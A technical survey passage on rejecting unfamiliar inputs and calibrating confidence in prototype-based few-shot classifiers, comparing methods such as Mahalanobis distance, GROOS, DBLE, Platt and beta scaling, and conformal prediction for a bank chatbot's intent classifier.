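Sharma and Mourya prove that for any threshold $\theta$ below 1, the classifier accepts only a bounded region around the prototypes. Suppose a query lies at distance $r$ from its nearest prototype. By the triangle inequality, its distance to any other prototype is at most $r$ plus the distance between the two prototypes. If $A_j$ is the average distance from prototype $j$ to the others, then

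$$U(z) \ge \frac{r}{r + A_j}, \qquad\text{so } U(z)\le\theta \text{ requires } r \le \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,A_j$$

On the line, $A_j$ is 2. A threshold of 0.5 therefore accepts only queries within 2 units of a prototype, while a threshold on the softmax confidence accepts every query beyond some point. The bounded region can still be large, since a threshold of 0.95 accepts queries up to 38 units away.

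The ratio doesn't correct for unequal spread. The limit on $r$ depends on how far apart the prototypes are, not on how widely each class scatters, so the compact rewards class may get as large a limit as the lost-card class. The ratio also mixes unfamiliarity with doubt between two known classes. A query at $z=0$, halfway between the prototypes, has a ratio of 1 and is scored as less familiar than a query at $z=10$. The effect is weaker with more classes, because the average then includes prototypes that are far from both candidates.

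The theory predicts very few false acceptances under idealised conditions. In a simulation with four classes and a threshold of 0.2, the ratio accepted 10.5% of random points in three dimensions and none of 5,000 in eight dimensions. The simulated points were spread evenly in all directions, whereas real encoders concentrate their embeddings in a cone.

The results on real images were much worse. Sharma and Mourya trained a ResNet-18 with eight-dimensional embeddings and learned prototypes, then computed many scores from the same embeddings. The table compares the ratio's AUROC with that of the best score on each dataset.

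| Known and unseen classes | Ratio | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 from CIFAR-10, 10 from CIFAR-100 | 0.639 | 0.826 (nearest neighbours) |
| 4 from CIFAR-10, 50 from CIFAR-100 | 0.604 | 0.817 (softmax confidence) |
| 80 and 20 from CIFAR-100 | 0.518 | 0.704 (nearest neighbours) |
| 4 and 4 types of blood cell | 0.716 | 0.823 (softmax confidence) |
| 6 and 3 types of colon tissue | 0.820 | 0.820 (the ratio itself) |

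The nearest-neighbour score uses an input's 50 nearest training examples. Picking the best score in hindsight biases the comparison against the ratio, but that bias can't explain gaps of 0.11 to 0.21. The scores were computed from the same embeddings, so the encoder had kept information about familiarity that the ratio did not capture.

These results don't show that the softmax over prototypes is reliable, because the softmax confidence in the table comes from a separate linear classifier that Sharma and Mourya trained on the frozen embeddings. The bank can't use the same nearest-neighbour score either, because it has only 25 examples in all. A similar ratio helped D-Proto a great deal in few-shot tests, so the ratio is worth trying on the builder's own test requests, but its bounded region doesn't guarantee that it will reject unseen inputs well.

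### Measuring distance in units of spread

Mahalanobis distance deals with unequal spread directly. It uses a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which records how widely the embeddings of class $k$ scatter in each direction and which directions vary together:

$$d_M^2(z,k) = (z-c_k)^\top\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(z-c_k)$$

If the dimensions vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the variance in that dimension. The same limit can then serve intents that vary by different amounts. Suppose that along one dimension, requests about rewards have a variance of 0.25 and reports of lost cards have a variance of 4. A request that differs from the rewards prototype by 2 units along only that dimension has a squared distance of 16, while a report that differs from the lost-card prototype by the same amount has a squared distance of 1.

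The covariance is hard to estimate from a few examples. Even in one dimension, if the embeddings follow a Gaussian, the variance estimated from five examples falls between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true variance 95% of the time.

The problem is worse in many dimensions. Five examples differ from their mean in at most four independent directions. If the embedding has 64 dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in the other 60, and the covariance matrix has no inverse. Taken literally, the formula would put any query that deviates even slightly in those directions infinitely far away. A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, ignores those directions, so an unseen input can differ from the prototype along them without increasing the computed distance.

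Many systems therefore pool the examples of all classes to estimate one shared covariance. They may also shrink it towards a sphere by adding a small multiple of the average variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = \Sigma + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a direction in which the examples don't vary gets a tenth of the average variance.

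In *RSAJEV*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this distance with cosine on aerial photographs. They used 16 examples per class and embeddings from a small multimodal language model.

| Test photographs and fine-tuning data | AUROC, cosine | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR95, cosine | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM, tuned on AID | 0.883 | 0.915 | 60.3% | 46.7% |
| UCM, tuned on its known classes | 0.912 | 0.943 | 38.1% | 29.0% |
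| AID, tuned on UCM | 0.994 | 0.987 | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| AID, tuned on its known classes | 0.991 | 0.994 | 3.2% | 2.5% |

UCM and AID are two collections of aerial photographs. The gains are clear on UCM, where cosine left room for improvement. On AID, cosine was already close to perfect, and in one test the change nearly tripled the share of false acceptances. Chen and colleagues suggest that the embeddings for AID are spread almost evenly in all directions, so the covariance has little to correct.

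The bank has less data for estimating a shared covariance. Its 25 examples span at most 20 directions after subtracting the five class means, while the covariance for the UCM classes could use 336 photographs. Sharing a covariance also removes the adjustment for each class, so the rewards and lost-card intents would again have the same measure of spread.

Jorgensen, Holodnak and colleagues (2022), in *Extensible Machine Learning for Encrypted Network Traffic Application Labeling via Uncertainty Quantification*, restored that adjustment after computing the distance. Their prototypical network sorts encrypted internet traffic into five categories, such as streaming and chat. It gives each input a p-value, which is the share of held-out examples from the predicted class that lie at least as far from the prototype as the input does. A low p-value marks the traffic as unfamiliar. Rejecting p-values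 below 0.05 should therefore reject about 5% of each known class, whether the class is compact or scattered.

The network flagged over 77% of the traffic from Zoom, a video-calling service outside its categories. After retraining with about two hours of labelled Zoom traffic, it still flagged 26%. The method also needs more data than the bank has. Jorgensen and colleagues fitted the covariances on up to 100 examples per class and set others aside for the p-values. With five held-out requests per intent, the share of requests lying farther out can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, which is too coarse for a 5% rule.

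Their distance is a variant called relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts the distance to the cloud of all training examples from the distance to the class:

$$M_{\text{rel}}(z,k) = d_M(z;\,c_k,\Sigma) - d_M(z;\,\mu_0,\Sigma_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of all classes together. Ordinary variation in dimensions that don't separate the classes adds to both distances and largely cancels.

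However, the subtraction can also remove the evidence that an input is far away. In a direction where all the class means are equal, the two covariances agree. An input far out in that direction is about equally far from both clouds, so the difference is close to zero, which is also about the average for known-class examples. The softmax has the same weakness in directions that don't distinguish the prototypes.

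### Learned covariances

Willette and colleagues tried to get a useful covariance from five examples by learning what covariances usually look like. Their method, ProtoMahalanobis, adds a second network that reads a class's support embeddings, minus their mean, and outputs

$$\Sigma_k = \Lambda_k + \Phi_k\Phi_k^\top$$

$\Lambda_k$ is a diagonal matrix with one positive variance per dimension. $\Phi_k$ has a few columns, each describing a direction in which several dimensions vary together. The diagonal version leaves $\Phi_k$ out. Both networks train on thousands of episodes, so the second can draw on earlier classes when five examples say little about a new one. The score for each class is

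$$s_k = -\tfrac12\,d_M^2(z,k) - \tfrac12\log\lvert\Sigma_k\rvert$$

The second term is a penalty for wide classes, which would otherwise gain an unfair advantage from their smaller Mahalanobis distances.

Even with good covariances, a classifier can be overconfident far from the prototypes, and unequal covariances can make this worse. If two classes on a line have variances of 1 and 4, a query 10 units from both prototypes gets a score about 37 higher for the wider class, and the softmax then gives that class a probability close to 1.

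### Noise that grows with distance

Willette and colleagues therefore add random noise to the scores at test time. They draw several noisy versions of the scores for each query, apply the softmax to each version and average the probabilities. The amount of noise depends on

$$h = \max\Bigl(\epsilon,\ -\tfrac1T\log\sum_k \exp\bigl(-d_M^2(z,k)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number and $T$ is a temperature for the noise. Apart from the limit $\epsilon$ and the temperature, this is an energy like the one in GEL, and it stays close to the squared distance to the nearest prototype. With ordinary squared distances and $T=1$, it is 1.9 for the bank's transfer request and 21.9 for the remote one. More noise makes the winning class vary from draw to draw, so the average moves towards equal probabilities. After training, Willette and colleagues raise $T$ until the noise no longer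 increases the log loss on known classes.

They describe $h$ as the variance of the noise but write it with a symbol normally used for a standard deviation, and the two readings give different confidences far from the prototypes. Suppose the prototypes are at −1 and +1, each class has a variance of 1, and $T=1$. At $z=1$, there is almost no noise and the confidence is 0.88. If $h$ is the standard deviation, the confidence is about 0.57 at $z=10$ and falls towards 0.5 farther out. If $h$ is the variance, the confidence is about 0.94 at $z=10$ and levels off near 0.92, because the typical size of the noise and the gap between the two scores both grow in proportion to the distance.

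### Spectral normalisation

The last component limits how much the encoder can stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs, which is meant to prevent feature collapse. Spectral normalisation limits stretching by dividing a layer's weights by an estimate of the layer's largest stretching factor. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, limit shrinking. If the layer itself never stretches a distance by more than a factor of 0.9, adding its input to its output preserves at least a tenth of the original distance.

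The guarantee doesn't cover the whole encoder in this study. Each of the encoder's four blocks ends in max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch and so can give different inputs the same output.

### What changed on unseen classes

Willette and colleagues tested each network on queries from classes outside the support set and computed the ECE. They had already applied temperature scaling to the plain prototypical network. On 5-way 5-shot Omniglot, its ECE was 0.685. Spectral normalisation alone left it at 0.694, while the diagonal version of ProtoMahalanobis reduced it to 0.340. The table also shows the effect on known classes:

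| Test | Unseen, plain | Unseen, new method | Known, plain | Known, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way 5-shot | 0.685 | 0.340 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 0.676 | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 0.471 | 0.322 | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 0.332 | 0.172 | 0.056 | 0.094 |

The meaning of these numbers depends on how the test labelled unseen queries, which the paper doesn't explain. The 0.172 is too low for every answer to have counted as wrong, and the paper's toy experiments also suggest that some counted as right. On random points far from two interlocking crescents, the diagonal version had an ECE of 0.157, but it would have been at least 0.5 if every answer had counted as wrong. The plain network's ECE there was 0.482, which is consistent with a network that is almost certain of every answer and right half the time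 by chance.

The test code therefore almost certainly gave each unseen query one of the $N$ class labels, perhaps by numbering the unseen classes like the known ones. If so, the mean confidence on unseen inputs in 5-way episodes is roughly the ECE plus 0.2. This confidence fell from about 0.89 to 0.54 on 5-shot Omniglot and from 0.53 to 0.37 on 1-shot miniImageNet. These are large reductions, but an ECE of 0.172 doesn't mean that the confidence was nearly calibrated, because the answers the code counted as right were wrong.

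On known classes, calibration got worse in all four tests. ECE rose negligibly on Omniglot but doubled on 5-shot miniImageNet, where the added noise probably made the classifier underconfident.

With energy as the score, the new method also separated unseen inputs from known-class queries no better than the plain network did. The AUPR was 0.994 for both networks on 5-shot Omniglot. On 1-shot miniImageNet, it was 0.609 for the plain network and 0.607 for the new one. The plain Omniglot network had thus already placed unseen characters far from the prototypes, and the softmax had discarded that distance. Someone who only needs to reject such inputs could set a threshold on the plain network's energy instead of using the new network. The miniImageNet encoder separated the two groups poorly with or without the new components.

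Willette and colleagues used the energy to compute the AUPR for every method, so these AUPRs don't show how well the new confidence itself would work as a rejection score. The main comparison also doesn't show which component lowered the confidence, because it doesn't include a plain prototypical network with the noise added. Two other methods with covariances computed from the support set, but without the noise, had ECEs of 0.654 and 0.692 on 5-shot Omniglot, so the noise may have caused most of the drop in confidence.

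One of those rivals, ProtoDDU, had an AUROC of only 0.119 on the crescents. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that the score ranks the inputs backwards. The cause may be a fault in how the method was adapted to few-shot tasks, so the result is weak evidence that a covariance estimated from five examples performs badly.

The experiments with corrupted images are stronger evidence for ProtoMahalanobis, because corrupted queries still have a correct label. Willette and colleagues kept the support examples clean and applied 17 kinds of corruption to the queries, much as a deployed chatbot compares misspelled requests with clean examples. Lowering confidence with distance clearly improved calibration when corruption moved queries away from their class. Averaged over all strengths of corruption, including none, the ECE on 5-way 5-shot Omniglot fell from 0.341 to 0.059, while accuracy stayed at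 about 61%. On miniImageNet, the ECE fell from 0.278 to 0.156, and accuracy fell slightly from 41.4% to 40.7%.

### Comparing a query with a fixed point

Kvinge and colleagues propose GROOS, which needs less computation. They add one reference point, the generic representation, which stands for the data as a whole rather than any one class. In practice, they use the origin. The classifier measures the query's distance to every prototype and to this point, applies a softmax to the negative distances, and rejects the query if the generic representation's softmax probability exceeds a threshold. Training episodes include unseen queries, so the encoder can learn to place them near the origin.

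For this to work whether or not a query's class is in the support set, the query must be closest to its own prototype, next closest to the generic point and farther from every other prototype. That is impossible in some arrangements. For example, if the generic point is at 0 on a line and the prototypes are at 1 and 2, any query nearer to 2 than to 0 is also nearer to 1 than to 0. If the support set lacks the class at 2, the classifier assigns queries from that class to the class at 1. Training avoids this by placing the classes in different directions from the generic point.

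Despite the extra point, GROOS doesn't keep the absolute distance. With prototypes at −1 and +1 and the generic point at 0, the distances to +1, 0 and −1 are 0, 1 and 2 for a query at $z=1$, and 9, 10 and 11 for a query at $z=10$. The softmax gives the generic point the same share, 0.24, in both cases. GROOS can therefore detect unseen inputs between the classes, but not beyond them.

Kvinge and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the distance to the generic point with a constant, which makes it respond to absolute distance. With a constant of 3, the "none of these" share rises from 0.04 at $z=1$ to 0.997 at $z=10$. But on CIFAR-100, this version's AUROC was 0.869, lower than GROOS (0.902) and the plain nearest distance (0.886). A trained encoder may seldom place unseen photographs far beyond the prototypes, in which case the weakness of GROOS hardly matters.

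GROOS is less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of images, because the encoder hasn't learned to arrange them around the origin. A centred version uses the mean of all support and query embeddings as the generic point. These are the AUROCs for 5-way 5-shot episodes:

| Training images, then test images | Nearest distance | GROOS | Centred GROOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, then other birds | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.895 |
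| ImageNet, then CIFAR-100 | 0.801 | 0.743 | 0.806 |
| ImageNet, then Omniglot | 0.855 | 0.746 | 0.821 |
| ImageNet, then textures | 0.727 | 0.752 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet, then fruit | 0.953 | 0.912 | 0.962 |

The centred version clearly beats the nearest distance only on textures, and it does worse on Omniglot. It also needs a batch of queries, 80 in these tests, to compute the mean. A chatbot receives requests one at a time, and the mean of its recent requests would shift with whatever customers were asking about. The plain nearest distance is therefore hard to improve on for someone using an encoder they didn't train.

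### Learning confidence from mistakes

The best evidence that distances can support a calibrated confidence comes from Xing and colleagues' distance-based learning from errors (DBLE). They trained ordinary image classifiers with the loss of a prototypical network and computed each class centre from the whole training set. Accuracy closely tracked an image's distance to the centre of its true class, but the true class is unknown when the classifier is in use.

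DBLE trains a small network, the confidence model, to estimate how far an embedding $z$ is likely to be from the centre of its true class. The network outputs a standard deviation for each dimension of $z$. The classifier draws 20 random points around $z$ with that spread, computes the softmax probability of the predicted class for each and averages the results. With prototypes at −1 and +1, a query at $z=0.5$ has a confidence of 0.88 under squared distance without sampling. Sampling with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers it to about 0.87, and a standard deviation of 1 lowers it to about 0.68.

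The confidence model learns only from training images that the classifier gets wrong. For each one, its loss is lower when the random points are closer to the correct centre. The embedding is fixed, so the points can reach a distant centre only if the spread is large. The model therefore learns to output a large spread for embeddings that resemble those of the misclassified training images.

These are the ECEs on known classes:

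| Images | Ordinary training | Temperature scaling | TrustScore | DBLE | Four networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.053 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.191 | 0.025 | 0.109 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.252 | 0.048 | 0.192 | 0.036 | 0.024 |

DBLE had the lowest error of the single-network methods on every dataset and roughly matched an average of four networks, with less than half as much computation to train. Its accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of ordinary training. TrustScore also uses distances, comparing how far an input is from the predicted class and from the nearest other class, but it did much worse on the harder datasets. The comparison slightly favours DBLE, because Xing and colleagues tuned its episodes for calibration but chose the other methods'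 settings by accuracy.

In another experiment, the confidence model learned from all training images instead of only the misclassified ones. The ECE on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.011 to 0.189, almost the same as with ordinary training. Correctly classified images dominated the training set, and the model learned to output a small spread nearly everywhere. The encoder was still trained with distances to class centres, so this training was not enough to calibrate the confidence.

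DBLE therefore does not support using a raw cosine or distance as a confidence. Following its method would take many labelled mistakes, which the bank's 25 examples can't supply, although a confidence model might learn from mistakes in episodes built from other chatbots' requests. Unseen inputs raise a further problem, which Xing and colleagues did not test. These inputs have no true class centre, so the distance that the confidence model learns to estimate does not exist for them.

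## Fitting scores to probabilities and setting a rejection threshold

DBLE needs many labelled mistakes, but developers can get a usable probability from much less data by fitting a curve to an existing score. They record the score of each held-out query and whether the answer was correct, fit an increasing curve from the score to the fraction of correct answers, and choose a rejection threshold on separate data. The curve and threshold are valid only for the encoder, classes and number of examples they used.

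### Choosing a score for each question

A score that is good at finding wrong labels among known-class queries can be poor at finding unseen inputs, and vice versa. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, studied only wrong labels, using CLIP, which labels an image by comparing it with the text embedding of each class name. AUROC is the chance that a correctly labelled image scores higher than a mislabelled one. Averaged over ten image datasets, it was 0.822 for softmax confidence, 0.650 for the largest score before the softmax and 0.594 for energy. The largest score and energy both keep the overall level of the scores, which can help with unseen inputs, but whether a label is right seems to depend more on how far its score exceeds those of the other labels.

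The paper's own method, TrustVLM, uses an image prototype for each class, made by averaging the embeddings of 16 labelled images. CLIP predicts a label from the class names, and TrustVLM adds the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and that label's prototype to the softmax confidence. The embeddings can come from CLIP's image encoder or a separate one, such as DINOv2. FPR95 in this table is the share of misclassified images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified ones.

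| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence from class names | 0.822 | 70.1% |
| Cosine with the DINOv2 prototype | 0.772 | 62.3% |
| Sum, with CLIP prototypes | 0.847 | 63.2% |
| Sum, with DINOv2 prototypes | 0.870 | 54.5% |

The prototype cosine alone had a lower AUROC than the softmax confidence, so the gain comes from combining the two. About half of the gain depends on the second encoder. Even with one image per class, the combined score beat softmax confidence alone, and the gain levelled off after about four images. The bank's classifier already uses prototypes, so the equivalent step would be to add a comparison with a written description of each intent.

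The sum can be as high as 2, so it isn't a probability and still needs a fitted curve. Dong and colleagues also didn't test it on unseen inputs. A sensible start for the bank is therefore to judge the label by softmax confidence, and to decide whether to accept the request by its distance or cosine to the nearest prototype.

### Sigmoid, beta and isotonic maps

An increasing map $g$ from score to probability never reverses the order of two queries. It therefore leaves the AUROC unchanged, apart from ties, and a threshold $\tau$ on the score accepts the same queries as a threshold $g(\tau)$ on the mapped value. The map changes only how the number is interpreted. Because an answer is either right or wrong, two-class methods are enough to fit the map, even when the classifier has five classes.

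The sigmoid map, also known as Platt scaling, has two parameters:

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$ gives the exact probability that an answer with score $s$ is right if the scores of right and wrong answers follow two Gaussians with the same variance. Suppose right answers have an average cosine of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and half of all answers are right. Then $a=20$ and $b=-14$, so an answer with a cosine of 0.8 has a 0.88 probability of being right. If 90% of answers are right, $b$ rises to −11.8 and the probability at the same cosine rises to 0.985.

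Platt's method also has protection against small samples. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, describe how it replaces the targets 1 and 0 with

$$\frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ count the right and wrong answers. If all 25 held-out answers are right, the target is 26/27 and the fitted map gives 0.96 for every score. A fitted temperature would fall towards zero in that case.

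The sigmoid suits raw cosines better than softmax confidences, which already lie between 0 and 1 and often bunch up near 1. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, point out that no sigmoid of this form leaves its input unchanged, so the method can spoil a classifier that was already calibrated. Their beta map has three parameters:

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c}\,(1-s)^b / s^a}$$

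With $a=b=1$ and $c=0$, beta calibration returns the score unchanged. With two classes, $a=b=1/\tau$ and $c=0$, it is the same as temperature scaling. Any logistic regression program can fit it, using $\ln s$ and $-\ln(1-s)$ as inputs. Kull and colleagues tested it on 41 datasets with Naive Bayes and two versions of AdaBoost, and no other method was ever significantly better. The clearest gains over the sigmoid came with classifiers that push their scores towards 0 and 1, as a softmax over large squared distances does.

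On the bank's 100 held-out requests, the best single temperature left an ECE of 0.08. A beta map with $a=b$, which adds the offset $c$, fits best at about $a=0.23$ and $c=0.12$. It turns the mean confidences of 0.96, 0.75 and 0.55 into 0.70, 0.59 and 0.54, close to the accuracies of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.53. But two parameters fitted to three bins will nearly always look good on the same data, and the standard error of $a$ is about 0.17. With so few requests, the builder can't be sure that confidence is much use for predicting accuracy.

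Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing step function without assuming any other shape. It sorts the held-out queries by score, starts with each outcome as its own step, and merges neighbouring steps whenever the lower-scoring one has the higher average. Suppose five queries in increasing order of cosine are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third merge into a step at 0.5, so the map is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. It then gives a probability of 1 to every query with a cosine at least as high as the fourth, based on two right answers.

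### How many held-out queries each map needs

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the number of held-out calibration cases from 32 to 8,192 on eight two-class problems. The sigmoid performed better than isotonic regression when there were fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the classifier. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression was always at least as good. Classifiers that were already well calibrated gained little from either method, and calibrating them on small sets made them worse.

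Recent comparisons also favour smooth maps. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) applied several methods to 21 classifiers on two-class tabular data. On average, log loss fell by 13.7% with beta calibration and by 9.75% with the sigmoid, but rose slightly with isotonic regression. Beta calibration helped in 67% of cases and the sigmoid in only half. The strongest classifiers seldom gained. Part of their loss may come from holding out calibration data, which leaves less for training, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of calibration itself.

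In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data and found that smooth maps outperform binning methods. They judged each method by its effect on measures such as the Brier score, which reflect how well a classifier tells classes apart as well as how well it is calibrated. Of the 21 classifiers Manokhin and Grønhaug compared, the one that did best on a measure related to ECE ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies.

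None of these experiments used few-shot classifiers, where held-out data are scarcest. Holding out each of the bank's 25 examples in turn gives only 25 scores, too few for isotonic regression and barely enough for a sigmoid. The builder can instead draw 5-way 5-shot episodes from other companies' chatbots, fit the map to thousands of queries from those episodes, and check it on her own requests. Queries from one episode share the same prototypes, so 1,000 queries from 200 episodes are more informative than 1,000 from ten. With thousands of queries, the choice of map matters less than whether the other chatbots' intents are as hard to tell apart as the bank's.

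### What Tacheny's fitted scale covers

Tacheny tested all three maps on raw cosines from the six text encoders, whose acceptance rates on the same sentence pairs ranged from 17.5% to 84.5% at a threshold of 0.8. He fitted the maps on 5,749 rated pairs and tested them on 1,379 others. His ECE compares the mean score in each bin with the mean human rating instead of accuracy. This ECE ranged from 0.042 to 0.359 for raw cosines and from 0.013 to 0.039 after fitting. The choice of map made little difference, since the three ECEs for any one encoder differed by at most 0.004.

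The maps differed for the most similar pairs. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the sigmoid can't exceed $1/(1+e^{-(a+b)})$. None of the sigmoid scores on the test pairs reached 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected every pair. Beta and isotonic maps don't have this limit, so they suit strict thresholds better.

Fitting also made one threshold usable with all six encoders. At a threshold of 0.8 on the raw cosine, the share of accepted pairs that people had also rated 0.8 or higher ranged from 29.0% to 73.4%. After fitting, it ranged from 78.9% to 85.9%. For the encoder that started at 29.0%, the share rose because a fitted score of 0.8 corresponds to a much higher raw cosine, not because the encoder improved. Any two encoders still ordered 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons between two pairs differently, depending on the encoders. No increasing map can remove that disagreement, because it leaves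 each encoder's ordering unchanged.

Calibration was worse on sentence pairs that people had rated under other instructions. When Tacheny applied the same maps to two such collections, SICK-R and STR-2022, the ECE rose to between 0.064 and 0.140. For three encoders, including the one with the best raw scores, the fitted scores were worse than the raw cosines on both collections. Different encoders still gave similar scores to the same pair, because all their fitted scores were too low. Tacheny suspects that the rating instructions caused the errors, but the sentences differed too, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

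The builder of a prototype classifier can reuse the procedure but not the fitted numbers, because they predict similarity ratings and come from pairs of single sentences instead of prototypes. She has to fit her own map from scores to probabilities for each encoder, using right and wrong answers as the outcomes. Even a change of rating instructions can spoil the scale, so a map fitted on data from other companies' chatbots will probably need correcting too.

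### Why a map fitted on known classes fails on unseen inputs

A map fitted on known-class queries gives only the first factor of the probability that the builder needs:

$$P(\text{right}\mid s) = P(\text{right}\mid s,\ \text{known})\times P(\text{known}\mid s)$$

The last factor depends on how many unseen inputs arrive and what scores they get, and neither can be estimated from known-class queries. In the earlier test of forty requests, three known-class and six unseen requests had a cosine of 0.6, so the factor there is 3/9. If known-class requests at that cosine get the right intent 80% of the time, the map gives 0.80, but only $0.80\times 3/9$, or 27%, of the answers are right. At a cosine of 0.9, with nine known-class requests and one unseen, the factor is 0.9, so the error is much smaller.

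The builder can fix this by adding unseen requests to the held-out data and counting every answer to them as wrong. She can also fit one map from the nearest cosine to the probability that a request is known, and another from softmax confidence to the probability that the label is right, then multiply the two probabilities. The product is an approximation, because each map uses only one of the two scores. Either way, the fit is valid only when unseen requests resemble the ones she collected and make up the same share of all requests as in her data.

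She can correct for a different share if the scores within each group stay the same. If she fitted the first map on a share $u_0$ of unseen requests and expects a share $u_1$, the odds that a request is known change to

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{(1-u_1)/u_1}{(1-u_0)/u_0}$$

Suppose a request with a given cosine has a 90% chance of being known when half of all requests are unseen. At the same cosine, the chance is 97% if one request in five is unseen and 69% if four in five are.

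### Setting the threshold

Once the builder has a probability of being right that accounts for unseen requests, she can set the threshold by comparing how bad the two mistakes are. If acting on the wrong intent is ten times as bad as asking the customer to rephrase, acting does less harm on average when the probability is above 0.9. Without such a probability, she can choose what share of unseen requests to accept. To accept about 10%, she sorts the scores of 200 held-out unseen requests and puts the threshold between the 20th and 21st highest.

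Suppose that at this threshold the false rejection rate is also 10%. These are the results for 1,000 requests:

| Share of requests that are unseen | Known-class accepted | Unseen accepted | Unseen among accepted | Known-class among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 720 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 2.7% | 31% |
| 80% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 31% | 2.7% |

If the classifier assigns the right intent to 90% of the accepted known-class requests, it is right on 88% of all accepted requests in the first row and only 62% in the second. The threshold's main drawback in the first row is that it rejects requests the bank could have handled, which make up nearly a third of all rejections.

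Estimating the error rates precisely requires enough test data. If two of 20 unseen test requests are accepted, the estimated false acceptance rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. With 20 of 200, it runs from about 6% to 15%.

### Adjusting confidence for unusual inputs

Even on the known classes, a single map from confidence to probability doesn't work equally well for all inputs. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) grouped photographs by the network's confidence and by how atypical they were. It fitted a Gaussian to each class's embeddings and defined an input's atypicality as the negative logarithm of its highest density under any class. Among photographs with confidence between 0.66 and 0.94, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.04 in the most typical fifth and by 0.35 in the least typical fifth. A map that uses only confidence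 applies the same correction to both groups.

Their remedy lets the temperature depend on atypicality $a(x)$ and adds a correction $S_k$ for each class:

$$\log p'(k\mid x) = \phi(a(x))\,\log p(k\mid x) + S_k + \text{constant}$$

The multiplier $\phi$ is a quadratic function with three fitted parameters, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. On balanced image datasets, the method lowered calibration error at all levels of atypicality. It did about as well as a method that computes the temperature with a neural network of millions of parameters.

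This can give different confidences to two inputs that would have equal confidence at any fixed temperature. For round Gaussians of equal width, atypicality is the squared distance to the nearest prototype plus a constant, so it is 20 higher for the bank's remote request than for the transfer request. If $\phi$ is 1 for the transfer request and 0.2 for the remote one, and there are no class corrections, their confidences are 0.91 and 0.36.

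However, Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed the method for unusual members of the known classes, and the fit may be wrong for inputs farther away. If $\phi$ falls linearly from 1 at a squared distance of 2 to 0.2 at 22, it reaches zero at 27 and is negative beyond that, so the classifier picks the farthest prototype. A builder using the method should stop $\phi$ at zero and include some remote inputs in the held-out data. She also can't learn corrections for the bank's classes from other companies' chatbots, so she would have to omit those corrections or collect more requests of her own.

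### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one label with a probability. Suppose the builder has 99 held-out known-class requests and wants the set to contain the right intent at least 90% of the time. She computes one minus the softmax probability of the right intent for each request and takes the 90th smallest value, say 0.7. For a new request, the set contains every intent with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If "pay my card from my savings" gets 0.5 for paying a bill and 0.4 for a transfer, the set contains both, and the chatbot can ask which one the customer meant.

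The guarantee requires the held-out and new requests to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. It requires no assumptions about the encoder. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025) applied the method to CLIP's class prototypes in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*. They warn that adapting the classifier with the held-out labels breaks exchangeability, so the bank can't also use its 99 held-out requests to build its prototypes.

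The guarantee also holds only on average across inputs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested a conformal method with a 95% coverage target on ImageNet and found groups of atypical, low-confidence photographs where the predicted set contained the right label less than 80% of the time. Using a separate threshold for each group largely corrected this, but the average set grew from 4.2 to 9.1 labels.

The usual guarantee doesn't hold for unseen inputs, because no set of known labels can contain the right answer. The bank's remote request has a softmax confidence of 0.91, so its set contains only the transfer intent. If the builder uses squared distance instead of one minus the probability, and the 90th smallest value is 10, the remote request gets an empty set, which she can treat as a rejection. This threshold limits false rejections to 10% on average but doesn't limit false acceptances. The transfer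 request, with squared distances from 2 to 7, gets all five intents, so distance is useful here for rejecting requests but not for choosing among labels.

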